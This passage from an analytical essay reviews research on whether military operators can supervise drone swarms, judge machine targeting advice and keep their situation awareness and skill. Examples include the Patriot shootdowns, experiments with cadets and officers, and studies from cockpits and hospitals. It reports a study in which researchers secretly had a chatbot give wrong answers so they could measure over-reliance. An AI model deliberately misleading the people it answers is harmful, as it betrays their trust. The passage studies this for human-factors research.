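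Operators were limited mainly by failing to notice problems, which accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the quieter mission and 72 percent in the busier one. Including waiting in the formula cut the estimated capacity in the busier mission by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the aid, with the smallest cut under the exception aid. Software that arms and fires weapons saves the operator those steps, but the operator still has to notice that an aircraft is flying into danger.

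Overloaded operators also differed in how they coped. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, but left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Temporarily neglecting some of the aircraft worked better, which suggests that operators need training in what to ignore, or aid that switches on when they are overloaded.

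This experiment does not show that exception is better than consent, because the two aids did different jobs. The adviser, which Cummings and Mitchell regard as the closest of their aids to consent, helped with scheduling, while the exception aid took over firing. In a 2002 study by Ruff and colleagues, people supervising up to four simulated aircraft performed best and were most aware of the situation under consent. A follow-up two years later found no difference.

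Consent can also become automatic. In simulations that Dunlap described in 2006, operators got used to accepting the aircraft's proposals, which were usually correct, and attacks on things that weren't targets increased at higher levels of automation. A reflexive approval protects people on the ground no better than an unused veto. Still, Cummings and Mitchell seem right that management by exception may suit reconnaissance, where a wrong action wastes time, but may not be acceptable for releasing weapons.

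### Redirecting missiles in flight

Cummings has also studied much larger groups of vehicles. Older Tomahawk cruise missiles couldn't change course after launch, but operators can give a newer version a different target in flight. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them as the situation changed. A map showed where the missiles were, and a matrix showed which missiles could still reach which targets. Operators could manage 12, but with 16 their situation awareness and three measures of performance fell significantly. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline between about 11 and 17 aircraft.

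The participants also received questions by instant message, such as how many missiles would hit their targets by a certain time. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, reports that many answered these before redirecting missiles, despite repeated instructions that the messages mattered least. People who were still answering ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile had lower overall scores. The correlation was about 0.29, so this habit accounts for only around 9 percent of the variation in scores, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. The finding is still a reason for caution about premise 3, because people may give their attention to whatever is easiest to deal with.

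People could supervise 12 missiles but struggled with four aircraft, largely because the missiles were more automated and flew only one way. Cummings and colleagues found a similar pattern across earlier simulations. Operators managed one or two aircraft when they did much of the navigation themselves, four or five with some help, and 8 to 12 when navigation was highly automated. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the missions differed and the researchers assigned the levels of automation afterwards.

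Under the review's classification, the missile software did all the navigation, but the operator still had to approve decisions about the mission. The largest group in the review therefore came from automating routine work and leaving the choice of target to a person, as the principle recommends.

### Calling a play

Under both consent and exception, the operator reacts to a proposal from the machine. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) suggest that operators delegate to machines much as they would to human subordinates. Their model is a sports team's playbook, in which a short name stands for a plan that every player knows. The operator and the software share a description of the possible tasks, broken down into smaller ones, and the operator can give instructions at any level of detail.

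For example, an operator might call the play "search valley" for three drones. The software would divide up the valley, plan the routes and decide which drone replaces one that runs low on fuel. The operator could leave all of this to the software or add limits, such as finishing within 20 minutes, staying away from the village and tracking vehicles without attacking them. The operator can specify these limits carefully before the mission, when there is time, and then call the prepared play during it with a few keystrokes.

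Delegation may reduce the influence that Layton and his colleagues found early recommendations had on pilots, because the operator has to form an intention before the software produces a plan. The operator also exercises high-level judgement by choosing the play and setting its limits. But these limits, like a confidence threshold set in advance, can go out of date. If refugees enter the valley after the operator calls a play that permits attacks, the operator has to notice them while supervising other vehicles.

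*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple version of a delegation interface in three experiments. Participants directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They used plays, set waypoints by hand, or did both. The results favoured the flexible interface, which is encouraging evidence for controlling a group by delegation. However, the game had a fixed aim, so the experiments can't show whether people choose well when aims conflict.

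### Trials with real aircraft

Fighter crews have begun to direct drones in flight, though only a few at a time. In a 2025 exercise in Florida, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two jet-powered XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. That October, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone over Nevada. Two drones per pilot is modest by the fan-out formula, but the formula assumes the operator has no other job, and these pilots were also flying fighters. The public announcements included no workload measurements. The flights are therefore good evidence that the links and controls work, but they don't show whether a pilot can judge a fight well while directing two more aircraft.

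The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate drones in combat. The unit usually sent out three drones at a time and had sent as many as eight. The crew was a planner, an operator and a navigator, compared with nine people for the same job without the software, but a typical mission still used one person per drone.

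Some of the most useful workload measurements come from 2021, when one commander in DARPA's OFFSET programme directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots by choosing from prepared tactics. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors. The workload often passed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. Such brief overload could still matter if it coincided with a critical decision, as the captain of the Vincennes made his entire decision within a few minutes.

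Developers now want commanders to direct such groups in ordinary language. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize competition for software that would turn a commander's plain instructions into orders for many drones. Such software would be quicker to learn than a playbook, but it would lack the agreed meanings that make a play safe to call. For example, an order to keep a road closed could mean watching it, blocking it or firing on whatever uses it.

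## Following or ignoring machine advice

Whether operators direct a swarm or read a ranked list of targets, some of the software's advice will conflict with what they can see for themselves. Premise 4 is that they weigh this advice on its merits. The usual concern in writing on military AI is that they will trust it too much. The experiments with soldiers and cadets support that concern less than one might expect, but several measured something narrower than trust.

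### Two opposite errors

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (acting on bad advice) and errors of omission (failing to act when there is no alert). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it made this error of commission, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. A pilot makes an error of omission by missing a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows but the autopilot doesn't flag.

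Jovchevski and his co-authors separate a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. Suppose software labels a vehicle a rocket launcher, and drone video of it is one click away. An officer who approves the label without opening the video shows the weak form. An officer who opens it, sees what looks like a crane lorry and still approves the label shows the strong form. They consider the weak form negligence and the strong form deference, in which a person gives the machine's output more authority than the evidence warrants. Making officers open the video would help only with the weak form.

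In both forms, the contrary evidence has to be accessible, meaning that someone with the right training could recognise it with reasonable effort. If a headquarters gives an analyst far too many targets to check, the resulting mistakes count on this account as the fault of whoever arranged the work, not as automation bias.

Some of the evidence for the strong form comes from medicine. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they gave up their own answer for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Time pressure didn't make them switch wrongly more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

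One could object that these experts were unsure of themselves and had good reason to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system can do, however confident the person feels. They are right, but they also classify the 38 harmful switches as bias because of their outcomes. A sensible policy of following advice will sometimes lead people to follow bad advice, so one bad outcome can't show that the policy was wrong.

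The opposite error is algorithm aversion. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed them.

### When the operator and the aid disagree

A simple example shows what calibrated reliance requires. Suppose an operator and an aid each classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and both kinds are equally common. The operator is right 80 percent of the time, the aid is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, 100 aircraft then divide up like this:

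| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 72 | 8 |
| Operator wrong | 18 | 2 |

The operator and the aid disagree about 26 aircraft, and the aid is right about 18 of these, or 69 percent. An operator who always refuses the advice gets 80 aircraft right. One who always follows it gets 90 right, the same as the aid working alone. The operator can improve on that only by recognising some of the eight cases in which the aid is wrong and the operator is right.

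An operator who follows the aid only some of the time needs a way to tell when it is likely to be right. Following it in a random 69 percent of disagreements would give the right decision in only about 57 percent of all disagreements, which is worse than always following it.

Operators could use image quality to decide when to follow a machine aid. Suppose half the images are clear and half are blurred. The operator correctly judges 95 percent of the clear images but only 65 percent of the blurred ones, while the aid is right 90 percent of the time on both. When the two disagree, the operator is right about 68 percent of the time on clear images, and the aid is right about 83 percent of the time on blurred ones. An operator who relies on their own judgement for clear images and on the aid for blurred ones is right 92.5 percent of the time overall, compared with 90 percent for always following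 the aid and 80 percent for always ignoring it.

The calculation changes if the operator and the aid make the same mistakes, as they might when both work from one bad photograph. In the extreme case, the operator is wrong about every aircraft that the aid gets wrong. The aid is then right whenever they disagree, but when they agree, they are right only 89 percent of the time instead of 97. An operator who treats agreement as independent confirmation will therefore be overconfident.

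Whether an operator should follow advice also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If the aid calls an aircraft hostile and the operator calls it friendly, the chance that it is hostile is 69 percent. If shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad as missing an attacker, the operator should fire only when that chance is at least 90 percent. The operator should therefore hold fire, even though the aid is probably right. An observer who counted rejected advice would record this decision as algorithm aversion.

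### An aid that contradicted the gauges

The best-known laboratory demonstration of automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight while doing a tracking task. Some had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed a response, and others had only the gauges. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

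When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the correct information was on the screen in front of them. Targeting officers seldom have a source that is always right, so the experiment is better evidence that the bias exists than of how common it would be in a headquarters.

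Researchers disagree about why people follow bad advice from machines. Skitka and her colleagues think people rely on the aid to save the effort of checking. Others think people overestimate computers. In a later study, Skitka's team found only a weak link between such beliefs and errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. If people mostly follow bad advice to save effort, asking officers whether they trust AI reveals little about what they would do on a busy shift.

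Experience does not reliably protect operators from automation bias. Mosier and her colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The bias can also occur without a second task to divide attention, as reviewers have found it in people whose only task was reading heart traces or scans.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at those identified as threats. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its operating modes. Operators can identify the tracked objects themselves or let the system do it. In semi-automatic engagement, the system ranks the threats and a person decides whether to fire, while in automatic engagement the system fires unless a person stops it. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement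 the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft's transponder didn't answer the battery's query. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen aboard.

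The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many models from around the world, although the Army could have narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms, and much of the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

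On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The two crews made different mistakes. The first accepted a wrong classification and acted on it, an error of commission. The second had no recommendation to accept or refuse, because the mode they were in had already determined the outcome. Better judgement of the machine's advice might have saved the Tornado, but the second crew most needed to know what their own order would do.

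The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that didn't suit the mission. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, agreed in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews trusted the automation uncritically. But he blamed the Army for automating control without working out what the remaining human role required, and for training operators through drills when they needed the expertise to question the system.

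It is less clear that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias in the strict sense. Jovchevski and colleagues list the shootdowns as examples, partly because crews had already seen incorrect displays. But their own test requires contrary evidence to be accessible in practice. The Patriot crew received no transponder signal from the aircraft, had poor communications and had a minute to decide. They could perhaps have reasoned that Iraq was unlikely to be firing an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had trained them to consider this.

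Premise 4 leaves the operator to weigh advice, but an army can settle much of this beforehand through default modes, drills and staffing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army with the Navy, which uses the comparable Aegis system. The Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying tracks and taught them that the system's components could fail. This didn't prevent the Vincennes disaster, in which the crew disregarded a correct altitude reading. There have been too few accidents on either side for the comparison to show which approach is safer.

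### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, the aircraft-identification test that West Point cadets later took. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft by its wings, wing tips and tail before seeing any advice. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser, AI or human, as extensively tested or still in testing.

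Their theory was that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would trust it too much, and those who know a lot would do neither. The results broadly followed this pattern. People with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to AI, over-reliance was greatest among those with a little, and the trend levelled off among those with the most. But this last finding rests on few people with much technical knowledge, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly.

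Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a suitable sample because there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. They repeated the experiment with 236 cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592) for the civilians.

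These percentages understate how often the bias occurred. The 516 and 1,592 trials match the number of easy rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong, but participants could follow wrong advice only when they received it, which by design was about half the time. When Kahn and colleagues restricted their statistical model to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, so the cadets' rate was still less than half the civilians'.

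The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. It reports aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. If about half the advice was right, both groups "rejected" close to 90 percent of the correct advice they received. The researchers probably counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Participants who were already right when they received correct advice had nothing to switch, so the researchers seem to have counted them as averse.

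The researchers acknowledge that their measure of aversion can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. A better measure would count only the trials in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer. Without such a measure, the finding that aversion was equally common in both groups, and much more common than automation bias, doesn't mean much.

Even genuine rejections of the advice might have been reasonable, because the experimenters made it wrong about as often as it was right. Cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds and would have done best to ignore the advice. Civilians identified 52 percent correctly in practice, barely better than guessing, so they lost little by following it. None of the participants knew how reliable the advice was, so it is hard to say how much they should have relied on it given what they knew.

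It is unclear why the cadets did better. They scored higher on knowledge and experience of AI, which fits the theory. But in the model of wrong-advice trials, neither this background nor accuracy in practice predicted who would follow bad advice, while being a cadet did. The researchers suggest that military education may be responsible, but say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common, so the cadets had three more years to see AI make mistakes.

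Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but in the experiment, "extensively tested" advice was wrong just as often as the rest. The same habit could therefore make cadets vulnerable to exaggerated sales claims.

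### Decisions to strike and shoot

*Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, came closer to a real targeting decision than identifying an aircraft on a screen, which has no consequences for anyone. They built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

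*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will defer to AI, but says a single study should be treated with caution.

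This is the most realistic of the military experiments, and it is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, not with how much trust the software deserves. Suppose officers approved 80 percent of the unjustified strikes that people recommended and 70 percent of those that software recommended. The comparison would show aversion to the software, even though the officers had trusted it far too much.

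For the same reason, it is unclear whether the explanations helped. More approvals are an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 short films through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching a friendly soldier. The stranger held either a rifle or a camera in one set, and either a gun or a phone in the other. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by object-recognition software. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying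 hostile intent.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, and note that they had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the most precise of its four statistical models, the margin of error for the effect of a correct label still included an improvement from 50 to about 60 percent correct. Trainees also had little room to improve on the films with a phone or a gun, where they chose correctly about 95 percent of the time in the sharper footage.

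The published estimates imply, assuming a standard logistic model, that trainees watching the sharper footage chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger held a camera, so they usually shot a person they should have spared. A correct label could have helped here, but there is no sign that it did. Ignoring the machine may have protected the trainees from wrong labels, but it did not correct this error, which was their worst.

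For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint survey, which randomly varies several features of a description to see which ones change people's judgement. The officers trusted AI for strategic-level decisions more when it was described as precise, served non-lethal purposes, left some control to people and came under international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

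Lushenko presents this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The survey does show that senior officers have discriminating views about AI in general, but it measured what they said they would trust and gave them no advice to accept or refuse. An officer may sincerely prefer systems with human control and still stop exercising that control after many correct recommendations.

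### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What the machine contributed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | An answer, shown after the participant's own | Changes of answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | An answer, shown after the participant's own | Changes of answer, sorted by whether the advice was right |
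| *Black Box Warfare* (2026) | 2,015 Israeli personnel | A recommended strike | Approval, compared with advice from people |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Labels on objects | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Nothing, only descriptions of AI | Stated trust |

These studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. The same person could follow wrong advice in a fifth of cases (automation bias in the West Point study), approve fewer strikes recommended by software than by officers (algorithm aversion in the Israeli study), and say in a survey that AI needs human control (thoughtful trust in the war college study).

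Another difference is that the Australian labels only described objects, while the Israeli system recommended strikes. In the earlier simulated command task, wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information. The Australian labels may have had little effect because they gave information rather than recommendations, and because trainees could look at the objects for themselves. Software that reports something the operator can't see, such as the contents of intercepted messages, would be harder to ignore.

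The stakes probably matter as well. People who consider a wrong strike much worse than a missed one should demand more certainty before approving a strike, particularly when civilians are nearby. This explains general caution, but not why participants would be more cautious with software than with an officer who supplied the same information. They may have thought that an officer could be held to account or would have noticed something the software missed.

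Warnings and time limits also differed. The Australian trainees were told plainly that labels could be wrong, which encourages people to look for themselves. Participants in the aircraft studies had only seconds to give a first answer, but they gave it before seeing any advice. Committing to an answer gives people a reason to defend it, so these experiments may underestimate how often people follow a machine's advice when they see it before answering.

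Research on chatbots suggests that people often follow machine advice even when it is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer certain puzzles incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with working without a chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about four times in five. Financial incentives and feedback helped, but many people still followed wrong answers.

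The participants in the Wharton experiments were civilians solving puzzles with little at stake, so the result doesn't show that officers would approve bad strikes at that rate. The result is more relevant to staff work. Much like the participants, an officer who asks a chatbot to summarise forty intelligence reports has a fluent answer, no answer of their own and a strong incentive not to check. If the summary leaves out a report that a building houses refugees, the commander may never learn of it, however carefully they weigh the strike.

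### What short experiments miss

Participants in the aircraft studies made 10 decisions, and the Australian trainees made 12, but an analyst might review 50 recommendations a day for months. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, it makes an error about once every two days, and an analyst who approves everything without looking is also right 99 percent of the time. If nobody tells the analyst about the errors, the analyst has no reason to start checking.

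Experiments usually include many machine errors because researchers need enough of them to count. This probably keeps participants more alert than they would be at work. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If this holds over months, the low rates at West Point are a poor guide to how people would behave with a reliable system in daily use.

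The aircraft experiments also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to revise an answer without first receiving advice. These errors matter greatly in targeting, where the software may fail to flag a clinic or a change of occupants. To measure them, researchers would have to observe whether people who expect the software to warn them notice when it doesn't.

Long use could also help people judge when to rely on the software. Analysts who work with it every day may learn, for example, that it confuses tractors with launchers in snow, and start checking those cases. Participants in a 12-minute survey could not learn this. To learn it, analysts have to find out what the object actually was, which troops on the ground may discover but analysts working from images often don't.

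A survey also leaves out the pressure that organisations exert. West Point cadets answered alone, with no superior waiting for more targets. Claims that Israeli analysts rubber-stamped the output of a system called Lavender concern prolonged work under wartime pressure, so the aversion found in *Black Box Warfare* neither confirms nor refutes them.

Armed forces could study daily use directly by planting known errors among real recommendations. Airport security agencies already project images of weapons onto scans of real luggage and record whether the screener notices them. Armed forces would have to make sure that no planted target reached a firing unit.

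## Situation awareness and skill when the machine does the routine work

An analyst who is willing to doubt the software must still be able to recognize its mistakes. Premise 5 is that operators and commanders keep the awareness and skill to do this after the machine takes over the routine work. The classic argument that they won't is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers had begun to control temperatures, pressures and flows.

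### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts by observing that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who monitors the system and takes over when something goes wrong.

1. The plant keeps its operators for abnormal cases, which take more skill than usual because something has already failed.
2. To handle such a case, an operator needs practised control skills, knowledge of how the process behaves, and a current picture of its state.
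3. People build and maintain all three by running the process themselves.
4. Automation stops them from running it.
5. Automation therefore makes operators worse at the job the plant keeps them for.

Most of her evidence is for step 3. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas beginners overshoot in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner. Knowledge also fades if people rarely recall it, and they understand it properly only after acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need time to form a picture of the current state, so those at manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

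Monitoring is no easier, because people's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer may also decide faster than the operator and take more factors into account, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. An analyst has the same problem when approving a target ranking built from more reports than anyone could read.

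Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, since their operators so rarely have to intervene.

Her argument applies less strongly where a process is cheap and simple to stop. She recommends that such a process shut down automatically, so that the operator doesn't have to rescue it. Staff planning a strike on a weapons cache often have a similar option, because they can wait if they distrust the software. Missile defence crews don't, as the Patriot crews found. The argument is therefore stronger for air defence than for deliberate targeting, as long as someone on the targeting staff notices that there is a reason to wait.

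Automatic control may hide a failure from operators by correcting for it. In February 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept compensating for the uneven thrust while the crew concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. A data-fusion system could similarly hide a sensor's failure by displaying older reports, so the map would still look complete.

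The 747's captain knew how to fly the aircraft but had lost track of what it was doing. An operator can lose this kind of awareness within an hour and may regain it with a few minutes of checking. Skill fades over months or years, and checking during the task won't restore it.

### Losing track during a shift

The most widely used account of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, divides it into perceiving (level 1), understanding (level 2) and anticipating (level 3). In the example of the vehicles near the village, an analyst at level 1 sees a fuel lorry beside the launchers. At level 2 the analyst understands that the launchers are about to leave, and at level 3 the analyst expects them to be passing the market when the missile arrives.

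Researchers measure awareness by freezing a simulation at an unexpected moment, hiding the screen and asking the operator what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used questions of this kind to study people choosing routes in a simulated driving task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. At the five levels of control, people decided alone, received recommendations, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or had no say (full automation). The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and awareness was lowest under full automation.

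Automation reduced the participants' understanding of the situation (level 2) but not their perception of it (level 1). They had evidently looked at the data, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working something out to being given it. If so, requiring officers to open the drone video before approving a target would ensure that they see the vehicle, but they might still not think about what it is doing there.

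*User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of cockpit automation, cites this experiment as evidence that a medium level of automation can make up for the awareness lost under full automation. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and her colleagues found no safe medium level, so one experiment is a weak basis for recommending one.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students play a game in which they eliminated coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were always too many boxes, so the students had to choose which to eliminate. The students shared the monitoring, planning, choosing and carrying out with a computer, and the split depended on which of ten levels of automation was in use. Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two trials the automation cut out three times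 for a minute each, and in the other two the researchers froze the game three times to ask the student about it.

Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer only helped to carry them out. They did worse when they and the computer generated plans jointly. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes what seems to be the same experiment. It also reports that students recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But when the computer chose between options, situation awareness was higher and workload lower.

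The result for awareness is the opposite of what Bainbridge's argument implies. This is likely because the game was hectic, so students who did not have to choose had more time to look at the screen. The effect of automation on awareness may therefore depend on how busy people were beforehand. It could improve awareness in an overloaded air-defence crew but reduce it in an analyst on a quiet night. However, the game lasted only minutes and had no equivalent of civilians, legal advisers or an enemy trying to deceive the players.

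Situation awareness seems to matter for performance. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted how well people performed, several of them in military operations and military aviation. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, also list accidents, such as the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

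Accidents are weaker evidence than experiments about loss of situation awareness. Sidney Dekker has objected that investigators compare what a crew knew with what later turned out to matter and call the difference a loss of awareness, which describes the accident without explaining it. Experiments that freeze a simulation to question operators are less open to this objection because researchers can choose the questions before they know how the trial will end.

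People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes her meta-analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings of their awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers she also cites, 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true of the same driver, since Autopilot frees drivers to look around at some moments and daydream at others. An officer's assurance that they stayed aware of the situation is therefore not good evidence for premise 5, and officers who don't know that their awareness is low have no reason to slow down and check.

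### Losing skill over months and years

People who stop using a skill altogether lose much of it. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and his colleagues combined the results of 53 articles and found that performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations on average after more than a year without practice. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Few officers who use software stop practising completely, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

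Airline pilots are a better comparison, because they supervise automation for most of a flight and sometimes still fly by hand. Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation seemed to keep these skills better.

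This is worrying for decision support, which automates thinking rather than hand movements. However, the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no scores from before they began flying automated aircraft, so some of the weaknesses may always have been there.

In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI software to highlight possible polyps. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

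The drop of six percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. But doctors were not randomly assigned to use the software, and critics pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, which could have left the doctors tired or hurried. Three months is also a very short time for experts to lose an ability built over years. Perhaps they had got used to waiting for the highlight and searched less carefully without it. A lost habit should come back faster than lost knowledge, but until it does, the effect on patients is the same.

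Someone who learns a job with the software may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers, mostly junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. That half finished slightly sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and scored about 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it. Among the engineers with the assistant, those who handed the coding over to it did worst, while those who asked it to explain things did much better. This comparison is less reliable because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

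None of these studies tested imagery analysts, targeting officers or military planners, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence for or against premise 5. The Air Force's DASH experiments compared staffs with and without software over days, so they measured how much the tools helped at the time, but not what staffs could still do without them after two years of use. Applying the results from cockpits and hospitals to a headquarters is an inference that is most reasonable for image analysis, which resembles searching for polyps, and much weaker for campaign planning.

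### How officers learn to command

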